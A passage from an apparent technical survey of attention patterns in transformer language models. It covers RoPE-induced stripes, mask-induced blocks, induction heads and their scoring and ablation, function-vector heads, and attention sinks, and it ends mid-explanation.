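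A stripe at lag 937 may be a side effect of periodicity rather than a sign of long-range memory. Du and colleagues test this with WavePrune, which drops each pair's contribution to the logit once the lag exceeds one full turn. In the Qwen3-8B head, this removed the ghost stripes. Without retraining, the model's score on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, rose from 35.7 to 40.0. Scores rose by smaller amounts on three of the four other models, but Llama3.1-8B's fell from 38.2 to 35.2.

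Most of these models evidently do not need the repeated rotations. But the missing stripes may not be the only cause of the gain, because WavePrune removes everything that fast pairs contribute at long range, including fluctuations that could interfere with a head's attention to distant content.

### Toeplitz logits and uneven weights

Even if the logits depend only on the lag, the weights do not. In row i, the weight at lag Δ is

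```
exp( s(Δ) ) / [ exp( s(0) ) + exp( s(1) ) + … + exp( s(i − 1) ) ]
```

The numerator is the same in every row. The denominator has i terms, one for each token that row i can attend to, so it grows down the map. For the two cosines above, the weight on lag 2 changes as follows:

| Row | Weight on lag 2 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.37 |

The logit at lag 2 is 8 in all five rows. Its weight drops between rows 10 and 20 because the later rows include lags 16 and 17, and by row 40 lag 37 has the same weight as lag 2. If only lag 2 had a high logit, the softmax denominator and the stripe would stay almost the same. A fading stripe therefore does not mean that the logit for that lag has fallen, and a plot of the logits is better for checking Toeplitz structure.

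Du and colleagues measured this dilution in a small model trained on number sequences in which each term depends on the previous four. They trained it on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested it on 4,096. Attention to nearby tokens fell to 76.7% of its earlier level, compared with 82.8% in a model that used WavePrune.

### What the proof about training assumes

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* also proves that gradient descent can produce a slash-dominant head, but in a much simpler setting than a real language model:

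- The model has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward blocks. Only the query matrices learn, one layer at a time.
- The task is to predict a number from examples in the prompt, in which each answer comes directly after its input.
- All token embeddings share one fixed component, which places them on a cone.
- The cosines of the faster pairs add up to approximately a pulse, with one high value at lag 0 and a nearly flat level at all other lags up to the length of the prompt.

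Under these conditions, the first-layer head learns to give almost all its weight to the previous token. The researchers plotted the summed cosines of the most active frequencies in the three real models and found a similar pulse. The pulse does not conflict with the theorem about infinitely many ghost stripes, because it has to hold only up to a fixed length.

The proof shows that the conditions are sufficient, but it doesn't show that large models get their stripes this way. The lag also comes from the task, since the same argument would give a stripe at lag 5 if each answer came five tokens after its input. This is another reason to doubt that the architecture alone explains the pattern.

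Stripes may also have a disadvantage. Jerad and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial languages, either with RoPE or with no position encoding. On a language that requires looking at the previous symbol, the models with RoPE generalised to longer strings than those without it at six of seven settings of the RoPE base. They did worse at every setting on two languages that require finding a symbol anywhere earlier in the string.

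### Blocks that come from the mask

To use hardware efficiently, developers usually pack several short documents into one training sequence. With a plain causal mask, tokens can then attend to the previous, unrelated document, as *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) explains. Many developers prevent this with an intra-document mask. *Regret Pre-training* (2026) writes this part of the mask as

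```
Mᵢⱼ = −∞   if tokens i and j are in different documents
```

As with the causal mask, the masked attention weights are 0 whatever the queries and keys are. An untrained model with random parameters would have exactly the same blocks, so their outline is not evidence of learning. We can learn about the head only from the pattern inside each block.

Developers decide whether the blocks appear when they choose the attention mask. *KORMo* (2025) compares four masks for a Korean-English model and adopts the intra-document mask, which gave an average benchmark score of 44.48%, against 43.38% for the plain causal mask. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) instead describes a mask that lets Korean documents attend to English documents in the same sequence, so that the model can learn links between them. A Korean and an English document in the same sequence would appear as two separate triangles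 in the first model and one connected triangle in the second.

The slowdown from masking depends on the implementation. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) reports a 4% drop in training speed with a fast attention kernel and 52% with a standard one.

Other masks produce smaller blocks. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes a diffusion language model, which learns to restore corrupted blocks of text. During training, tokens in the corrupted copy of the text can attend to other tokens in that copy only within the same block. The mask also prevents attention between documents.

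A mask can also interrupt a learned pattern. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) uses a mask that lets tokens in a prompt attend to later tokens in the same segment. One head's attention map showed an almost perfect diagonal just above the main one, but it broke between the system prompt and the user's prompt, where the mask blocks attention to later tokens.

A researcher has to permit attention across the boundary to test whether a head would keep to its own document by itself. If two documents are the same length, a head that spread its attention evenly would direct about 69% of the attention from the second document's tokens to the first document. A much lower share would be evidence that the head favours its own document, but a head with a previous-token stripe would also score near zero without detecting the boundary. Comparing attention between tokens the same distance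 apart, within and across documents, would control for this.

### Blocks that follow the text

Sentence boundaries can produce a block-like pattern without a special mask. If each token attends to the most recent full stop, each sentence appears as a short vertical bar, further to the right than the one before. On a reduced plot, this staircase is easy to mistake for filled blocks.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traced this behaviour to the weights of one model. A query component and a key component in the same layer together raise attention to earlier full stops, commas and newlines. Two heads attend to boundaries a few tokens back, while another attends to boundaries many tokens back. *Think in Sentences* (2026) inserted markers between sentences. On maths word problems, the last token of each sentence attended much more to these markers than to ordinary tokens or punctuation.

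Some heads also seem to group words into phrases. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (Mareček and Rosa, 2019) examined translation models and found runs of neighbouring tokens that all attend to the same position in about two thirds of the heads. Mareček and Rosa built phrase trees from these runs without using any grammatical information, then compared them with a standard parser's output. For English, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was about 33%, compared with 27% for a simple balanced tree and 22% for the same method on an untrained network. So training did add some phrase structure, although most of it did not match the parser's. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* found square structures in code models that vary in scale and frequency from head to head.

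### Can a fixed map replace attention?

Heads that follow fixed patterns may not need to compute attention from the text. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which read text in both directions. They replaced each head's attention map with its average over many texts, froze the model and trained a small classifier on top for each of six tasks. Replacing every map lowered scores by 8% on average. Replacing half the maps, starting with the heads that seemed to depend least on the input, made little difference in almost all cases.

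About 90% of the average maps had a diagonal pattern, and about 40% put most of their weight on special marker tokens. But a plain diagonal band was a poor substitute. Hassid and colleagues also tried a Toeplitz matrix whose weights decline with distance, with these results for the smaller RoBERTa:

| Map used in every head | Grammatical acceptability | Named entities | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
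| Computed from the text | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Average map | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Toeplitz band | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| All zeros | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The 8% average hides differences between tasks. On named entities, the average maps recover most of what attention contributes. On acceptability, they lose a third of the original score, and the Toeplitz band does no better than zeros. The paraphrase column is hardly informative, because the model scores 0.80 with no attention.

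The loss was also larger on predicting masked words, the task these models were trained on. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models are too specialised in that task to adapt to the change, and ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task, did lose less. Stronger models lost more than weaker ones. The test shows that a fixed map for each head was enough for many heads in 2022-era models that classify text. It did not cover models that generate text, where a head may have to find a particular name thousands of tokens back, which an average map cannot do.

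## How is an induction head recognised, and how much does its stripe prove?

Induction heads are the best-studied heads that search the text for a particular earlier word. On repeated text, an induction head's attention plot shows a diagonal stripe that looks just like a positional head's, but the stripe's offset comes from the text rather than the position encoding.

### Two heads on a repeated text

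Suppose that a model has read A B C D A and has to predict the next token. A single attention layer cannot find the earlier B. An attention logit depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares, and at the start the vector for B contains nothing about the A before it. Another head has to put that information there first, so the circuit takes three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. Position 2 now contains both "B" and "comes after A".
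2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 5 from the current token, A. Its keys come from the marks that the first head left. The query for A matches the key "comes after A", so the head attends to position 2.
3. The induction head's OV circuit reads B from position 2 and raises the logit of B as the next token.

The same steps at the following tokens give this map for the second half of the text, where # is a high weight:

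```
          A  B  C  D  A  B  C  D
row 5  A  .  #  .  .  .
row 6  B  .  .  #  .  .  .
row 7  C  .  .  .  #  .  .  .
row 8  D  .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .
```

The text repeats every four tokens, so the stripe lies three tokens back. In general, the stripe lies N − 1 tokens back when the text repeats every N tokens. Step 2 uses only B's mark, while step 3 depends entirely on B's identity.

Researchers at Redwood Research tested this account in two-layer models without feed-forward blocks and reported the results in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). They replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's effect on the loss (the model's prediction error) remained. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token preserved 99% of its effect. For the induction head, attention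 to exact matches and to the first token preserved about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, which leaves about a quarter unexplained even in a tiny model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, although the principle stays the same.

The induction head's stripe does not show which circuit produced it, because two circuits give that head the same attention map. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of the second in GPT-2, where an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copy and fetches that copy's position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends there. The earlier head's stripe distinguishes the two circuits, since it is N tokens back in this one rather than one token back.

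Researchers can compare heads' weights to find out which heads work together. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored how strongly the directions that one component writes to overlap with those that another reads from. The strongest links between heads included the known induction circuits, although the method used no text. Wang also grouped the heads by these links. Ablating one group, which contained all five known induction heads, removed 94.7% of the model's copying from context. That group also included heads with other known roles, so the figure does not measure the effect of the induction heads alone.

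### Prefix matching and copying

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that shows both prefix matching (attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token) and copying (raising the logit of the token it attends to) on repeated random tokens. An attention map shows prefix matching but not copying.

They measured copying by translating the head's output directly into next-token logits and checking how much of the increase went to the attended token. The score runs from −1 to 1. Three heads from a model with 13 billion parameters had these scores:

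| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head has a clearer stripe than the literal copying head but copies much less. When a text gives the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attends to the next word's equivalent in the earlier languages. Its stripe meanders because the languages differ in word order and length. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers have to process the head's output, which would explain the low copying score.

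The third head matches categories as well as exact tokens. In one list, each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and the combination of categories determined the number that followed, as in "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". About 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to earlier lines of the correct type. Its stripe on random tokens doesn't show this ability.

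In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads have the right stripe but do the opposite of copying, so they do not count as induction heads.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives another reason to measure the OV side. It searches for the training examples that promote induction heads, and the search worked better with a probe that covered the whole head than with one that covered only prefix matching.

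### The induction score

The induction score turns the stripe into a number. The usual method is to feed the model N random tokens followed by the same N tokens again and to average the weights along the expected diagonal. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write it as

```
score = 1/(N − 1) × Σ A(i, i − N + 1),   for i = N + 1 to 2N − 1
```

where A(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j. For A B C D A B C D, the score is the mean of the weights from row 5 to column 2, row 6 to column 3 and row 7 to column 4. It is 1 if the head always puts all its attention on the expected token.

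Random tokens are important because ordinary text can produce the same attention pattern in other ways. A head could attend from "Harry" to an earlier "Potter" because the two words go together, without detecting that "Harry" has been repeated. With random tokens, repetition is the only cue the head can use.

The number of copies and sequences varies between papers. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) repeated 50 random tokens once and averaged over 1,000 sequences. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) used five sequences, each with four copies of 50 tokens. A token in the fourth copy has three correct targets, so the map can have up to three stripes.

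Scores from different papers are not always comparable. In Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, with a maximum of 0.98. For the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Bajaj and colleagues report a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which would put most heads above 0.3. The change of model version can hardly explain this gap, so the two groups probably computed or normalised the score differently. Ranking heads within one study is safer than applying a fixed threshold across studies.

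### Changing the period

A positional head can also get a high induction score. A head that always attends 49 tokens back, whatever the text, produces a perfect stripe on text that repeats every 50 tokens and scores nearly 1.

Changing N separates the two. If the same test uses a sequence of 80 tokens, the results should be:

| Head | N = 50 | N = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | Stripe 49 back, high score | Stripe 79 back, high score |
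| Positional head with offset 49 | Stripe 49 back, high score | Stripe 49 back, score near 0 |
| Head that attends to the earlier copy of the same token | Stripe 50 back, score near 0 | Stripe 80 back, score near 0 |

Changing the repetition period moves the induction stripe but not the positional stripe. Text without repetition is a useful second control, because only the positional stripe should remain.

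With N = 50, a false positive is fairly unlikely, because strong positional stripes tend to lie only a few tokens back. A short period makes one more likely. On text that repeats every three tokens, any head with a strong stripe two tokens back would get a high score. The same problem arises when someone notices a stripe in the attention plot for a log file or a table with a regular layout, because the experimenter did not choose the period.

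The exact offset matters because a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token also has a stripe that moves with N, but one token further back (last row of the table). GPT-2's alternative circuit uses such a head in its first step. A one-token difference may not be visible in a reduced heatmap, so checking the offset requires the original attention weights.

Repeated text also cannot show how many tokens a head has to match. A head that compares only the current token and a head that compares the last three produce the same stripe, because all three tokens match in an exact repeat. But in a text such as A B C … X B D … A B, a head that matches one token should divide its attention at the last B between C and D, while a head that matches two should favour C.

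### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th.

They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same period, and the training loss had a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-head circuit, showed no such change.

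The predictions changed as one would expect from copying. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things can appear together without one causing the other. The models might have learned at this point to combine heads in different layers, which could produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility and ran two further experiments.

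First, they changed the architecture so that each key was a learned blend of the current and previous tokens' keys. This lets a single head match the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then also showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

Second, they ablated individual heads in small models of at most six layers. In those with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning, by their measure, came from induction heads. They considered the same result suggestive but less conclusive for models with feed-forward blocks, because those blocks can interact with the heads in complicated ways. They did no ablations on the larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence there was correlational and came from only about 15 points in training.

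The published ablations also kept every later attention map fixed as in the normal run, so they measured only what a head contributes through later value vectors and the output. A previous-token head contributes to the circuit mainly by changing where the induction head attends, and the ablations therefore missed most of its effect. A small effect in this experiment does not show that previous-token heads are unimportant.

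### Removing the heads or blocking the stripe

Crosbie and Shutova tested larger models and measured few-shot learning accuracy instead. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains several solved examples of a task followed by a new question.

In one task, repeating four-letter sequences such as X H X H had the label "Foo" and random ones such as Z E W F had the label "Bar". Other tasks used recursion (V D D D), centre-embedding (X B V B X), or pairs of word categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to infer the rule from the prompt.

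Crosbie and Shutova ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B by prefix-matching score and took the top 1%, or about ten of its 1,024 heads. In one experiment, they replaced these heads' outputs with averages. In another, they left the heads in place but set their attention to −∞ before softmax wherever the induction pattern would appear. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Task | Full model | Top heads removed | Only their induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
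|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 74.6 |
| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 76.5 |

The first three tasks had 10 examples per prompt and the last had 20. Blocking the pattern did 80% to 97% as much damage as removing the heads. This is much stronger evidence than the stripe alone, because it shows that these attention weights affect the answer.

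However, Crosbie and Shutova blocked more than the stripe itself. In the letter tasks, they prevented each token from attending to labels, newlines and colons that had followed the same kind of token earlier. The final colon could therefore not attend to any earlier label in these heads. This would also have impaired a head that reads labels for some reason other than induction. They used only randomly chosen heads as a control, and it would have been useful to also block an equal amount of other attention in the same heads.

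The second model, InternLM2-20B, lost even more accuracy from blocking than from removal. With 3% of heads, accuracy on the repetition task fell by 15.6 points after removal and 26.9 after blocking. This may be because softmax attention weights always sum to one. A head whose preferred tokens are blocked must attend to others and may add misleading information, whereas a removed head contributes only its average output.

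They also removed heads, without blocking patterns, on ordinary language tasks and measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. For sentiment, it reduced the benefit by 113%, so accuracy was lower with ten examples than with none. Hate speech detection was an exception, with no clear difference from random removal.

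### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt argue that much of this effect may come from another kind of head, the function-vector head, which carries a compact summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. If the examples are pairs of opposites, such as hot and cold, the head's output helps the model produce the opposite of whichever word comes next.

The procedure for finding these heads, which other researchers introduced in 2024, has three steps:

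1. Run many prompts for one task and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Insert the saved average into the head while the model reads the shuffled prompt, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

The rise is the function-vector score. Measuring it requires an intervention, whereas the induction score can be read from an attention map, so no pattern on a heatmap identifies a function-vector head.

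The summary works outside its original prompt. When Yin and Steinhardt added the combined output of the top function-vector heads to each model's hidden states, most models regained most of their lost accuracy on shuffled prompts.

One study compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads by each score. No head was in both groups in seven of the models, and between 5% and 15% were in both in the other five. But the scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly for function-vector score. A list of heads with high induction scores can therefore easily include some that matter for a different reason.

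Ablations confirmed this. Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top-scoring heads of each kind, ignoring any overlap between the two groups. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

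The selection method gives function-vector heads an advantage in this comparison, because they are selected for improving answers on few-shot tasks, while induction heads are selected for where they attend. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for choosing and testing the heads, which prevents simple overfitting but does not remove this advantage.

The two kinds also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, although some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. A stripe in an early checkpoint may therefore belong to a head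 that does something else by the end of training.

### Why the studies reached different conclusions

Part of the disagreement arises because the papers measured "in-context learning" differently. Olsson and colleagues used the fall in loss over the course of a text, while Yin and Steinhardt used few-shot accuracy. When Yin and Steinhardt also measured the fall in loss, the ranking reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this measure more than function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed in larger models.

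This makes sense because ordinary text repeats itself. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, already appear earlier in the same 4,000-token context, so copying is often a good guess. But the opposite of a new word usually isn't among the examples in the prompt, so no head can copy it from there.

Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy, as did Crosbie and Shutova, so the choice of metric cannot explain why their results differ. Two other differences matter. Crosbie and Shutova chose heads by prefix matching alone, without excluding function-vector heads. They also used tasks in which the correct answer, "Foo" or "Bar", always appears in the prompt, so a head that finds the right earlier label can copy it.

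Sparing the heads that score highly on both measures leaves open whether they contribute through their induction pattern, their task summary or both. Blocking only the induction pattern in these heads would help to answer this, but neither study did so.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in newer 3-billion-parameter models. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the improvement between early and late tokens. The damage from removing induction heads also grew with position in the text, whereas for function-vector heads it mostly levelled off.

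Kapl and colleagues compared a conventional model with a looped one, which passed its input through the same block of layers twice. By the end of training, the top heads in both models had similar prefix-matching scores, but removing larger numbers of induction heads hurt the looped model more on both measures. Two models can therefore have similarly strong stripes but depend to different degrees on the heads that produce them.

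Smaller studies have found similar results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small models whose best heads scored between 0.869 and 0.978. These scores did not significantly predict how much the models gained from context, although with only eight models a real relationship would be easy to miss. Removing the best head reduced copying, so the head is involved, but it is not necessarily the main component. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the feed-forward block in the same layer reduced copying more, by 2.16 compared with 1.41 on the study's scale.

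*From Copying to Composition* (2026) silenced the 16 Pythia heads with the highest induction scores. The model's accuracy on combinations it had been shown fell from 0.66 to 0.26 in one test and from 0.81 to 0.56 in another. Its rate of exact answers for new combinations rose only from 0.03 to 0.07 and from 0.05 to 0.11. So these heads contributed to copying, but copying was not the main obstacle to composing new answers.

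### From a stripe to the next word

If induction heads determined the output, repeating a single word should be enough to make the model predict the word that followed it earlier. Bajaj and colleagues tested this by giving the model 500 common words in random order, then repeating one word from the middle of the list. They averaged the results across 5,000 shuffles to cancel out associations between particular words.

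Several models, including the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, gave the highest probability to the word that followed the current word's earlier occurrence. The base version of Mistral favoured repeating the current word. Llama's probabilities were nearly flat.

Removing heads in order of induction score, starting with the highest, weakened the preference for the following word. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the probability of that word was 4.3% with only the top head removed and 1.4% with 100 removed. In Qwen, it fell from 0.42% to 0.02%. Removing random heads usually strengthened the preference, which suggests that some other heads suppress this kind of copying.

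The Llama result is a reason for caution about what a stripe proves. The instruction-tuned model gave the following word a probability of about 0.065%, less than the 0.2% it would get if all 500 words were equally likely. Yet in Crosbie and Shutova's tests, the closely related Llama-3-8B had heads with nearly perfect stripes. The induction score comes from long repeated passages, where many tokens in a row match, and one repeated word may be too weak a cue.

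A second experiment supports this explanation. Bajaj and colleagues gave the models ten lists of 14 letters. Each of the first nine lists was followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the tenth itself. Llama and Qwen learned this task, and removing induction heads reduced their performance more than removing random heads did. Mistral and Gemma did not learn it reliably, so this result covers only two model families.

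### Better copying with fewer induction heads

The number of stripes is also a poor guide to how well a model copies. Godey and Artzi trained models with an explicit copying component in addition to the usual output layer. This component, the copy-paste head, assigns a probability to every earlier position and proposes the token found there. The final prediction is a mixture:

```
p(next token) = (1 − λ) × p(usual output) + λ × p(copied token)
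```

The model computes λ, the share given to copying, separately for each token. It learns when and what to copy through next-token prediction alone.

Godey and Artzi counted the attention heads with an induction score above 0.3 in models with 1.7 billion parameters. On a random sequence of 64 tokens repeated once, the conventional models had 13 to 15 such heads and the copy-paste models had four. But two of the three copy-paste designs, one with full attention and one that mixed full and short-range attention layers, predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. The conventional models got worse as the sequences grew. With 1,024 tokens repeated once, the conventional full-attention model had a loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving every token equal probability.

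The copy-paste models still use induction, since the new component seems to take over work that conventional models spread across many heads. To predict a repeated random sequence correctly, the component has to point N − 1 tokens back, so the familiar stripe would appear in a map of its own weights but not in a grid of the ordinary attention heads.

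## Why do so many heads attend to the first token?

On the attention maps of most large language models, the most striking shape is a bright vertical line down the left edge. In a head with a strong line, the top rows might look like this:

```
row 1   1.00
row 2   0.93  0.07
row 3   0.90  0.03  0.07
row 4   0.91  0.02  0.02  0.05
```

In many heads, tokens give most of their attention to the first token, whatever word the text starts with. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention, and 83% in one layer.

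### From null attention to attention sinks

Vig and Belinkov left the first token out of their GPT-2 analysis in 2019, when attention to it was regarded as "null attention". This attention turned out to matter in 2023, when researchers tried to make models process endless streams of text. When generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with every token. Window attention saves memory by keeping only those of the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), by Xiao and colleagues, reports that this method fails once the first tokens drop out of the cache. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose drastically, then returned to about its old level when the researchers put those tokens back. According to Rizwan and colleagues, keeping four of them is enough. Xiao and colleagues named these tokens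 attention sinks because their meaning seemed irrelevant.

The failure follows from the softmax formula. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to all the others. Without the first token, softmax divides the whole weight among the others, so each of their weights becomes ten times as large. A head that used to add almost nothing to the residual stream now adds ten times as much. Cropping the first column of a plot and rescaling the rest also makes the other weights look ten times as large, but removing the token from the model changes its output.

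The causal mask makes the first token different in two ways. Every later token can attend to it, which Xiao and colleagues think makes it easier to train as a sink. The first token can also attend only to itself, so no head ever mixes other tokens into it. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tests the second property by forcing a token in the middle of a text to attend only to itself in every layer. With this change at position 8 or 32, the share of heads with a sink at that position rose in all five models, so a token can become a sink without being first. The share reached 47% to 85% in four of the models, but only about 9% at position 32 in the fifth.

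*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu et al., 2024) supports this, reporting that the sink disappears in Llama and Mistral models when a text repeats a single token. In such a text, every position has the same value vector, so any weighted average of these vectors is that same vector. The positions therefore stay identical from layer to layer, and nothing in the first token's vector distinguishes it from the rest.

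### Counting sinks

To compare models, Gu and colleagues count the heads that have a sink. Their measure, the sink ratio, is

```
Sink_k(ε) = (1/L) Σ_l (1/H) Σ_h  1[ α_k(l,h) > ε ]
```

where L is the number of layers, H the number of heads per layer, and α_k(l,h) the average attention that head h of layer l gives to token k. The bracket counts 1 if this average exceeds the threshold ε and 0 otherwise. For the first token, k is 1 and the average covers every row of the map. A common threshold is 0.3.

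Suppose that a model has eight heads whose average attention to the first token is 0.92, 0.71, 0.46, 0.38, 0.33, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.03. The sink ratio depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Heads above it | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% |

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best threshold, but they preferred a strict one that is not very sensitive to text length. Comparisons may depend less on the threshold than the percentages themselves do, since the main trends in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* were the same at all four thresholds in the table. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports its scores at both 0.3 and 0.4, so readers can check whether its comparisons hold at both.

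The text also has to be the same length in every comparison. Gu and colleagues use 64 tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1 in row 1, 1/2 in row 2, 1/3 in row 3 and so on. This averages 0.07 over 64 rows but 0.34 over eight, so on a very short text a head with no preference would count as having a sink.

Su and colleagues describe another rule, which counts a token as a sink if its column of the map adds up to more than, say, 1,000 times the average column total. Each row sums to one, so the average column total is 1. No column total can exceed the number of tokens, so with this threshold a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can never have a sink, however bright the line.

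Both rules can also miss sinks if applied only to the first token. In BERT, many heads attend to the special markers that open a text or separate its parts, and some of the deepest heads attend to punctuation. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, the first position was the strongest sink less than 0.1% of the time.

### Heads with nothing to read

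The most common explanation of sinks is that softmax gives a head no way to attend to nothing. Suppose a head links pronouns to names and the current token is a comma. The head's attention weights still have to sum to one, and spreading them evenly would add an average of unrelated tokens' values to the residual stream. But if the first token has a very small value vector, the head can attend to it and add almost nothing.

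Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, calls this abstention. In a 124-million-parameter model that Wang trained, the first token's value vector was on average 0.42 times as long as those of the fifth and later tokens. In a 350-million-parameter model, the ratio was 0.36.

Rizwan and colleagues tested whether sinks depend on how often a model must produce an output with little to read. They trained small models to find a value hidden in filler text. When the models also had to predict the next token at every position, 31.6% of their attention went to the first token. When only the final answer counted, the share was 4.9%, though the models found the value about equally often. This fits the explanation, but the models had only about a million parameters, and the 31.6% is an average of three training runs that gave 8.9%, 40.5% and 45.5%.

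Some heads seem to be inactive on nearly all text, not just on text that lacks what they respond to. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng et al., 2026) measures each head's activity as one minus its sink weight. In the paper's 2-billion-parameter models, the same few heads were active on every dataset, while many others did little. Adding a training objective that spread activity more evenly across heads raised the ordinary model's average benchmark score from 45.5 to 46.8. Some of this inactivity may therefore be an unhelpful side effect of training.

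### Keeping tokens distinct

Barbero and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks keep heads from mixing too much information between tokens. Each layer adds an average of other tokens to every token, and over many layers this can make the tokens alike.

For example, suppose two tokens are represented by the numbers 3 and 1, and each layer adds their mean to both. (This ignores the causal mask and the weight matrices.) The numbers become 5 and 3 after one layer, 9 and 7 after two, and 17 and 15 after three, so the ratio between them falls from 3 to about 1.13. If each token instead gives 90% of its attention to a sink with a value of zero, each layer adds only a tenth of the mean. After three layers the numbers are about 3.7 and 1.7, and the ratio is still about 2.2.

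This explanation is compatible with abstention. A head can attend to the sink because nothing else is relevant, and training can favour this because it keeps tokens distinct. Wang, Súkeník and colleagues (2026) proved that a sink pattern is equivalent to a zero output and that sinks can prevent tokens from becoming too similar.

### Catch, tag, release

A sink with a large value vector would instead make the same addition to every token that attends to it. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that models use such additions as tags. In their account, a group of tokens attends to the sink, the head adds a common tag to them, and a later layer uses the tag to find the group again.

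They illustrate this with a two-layer model that has to average the numbers after a separator. Given 4, 9, separator, 2, 6, the answer is 4. It works as follows:

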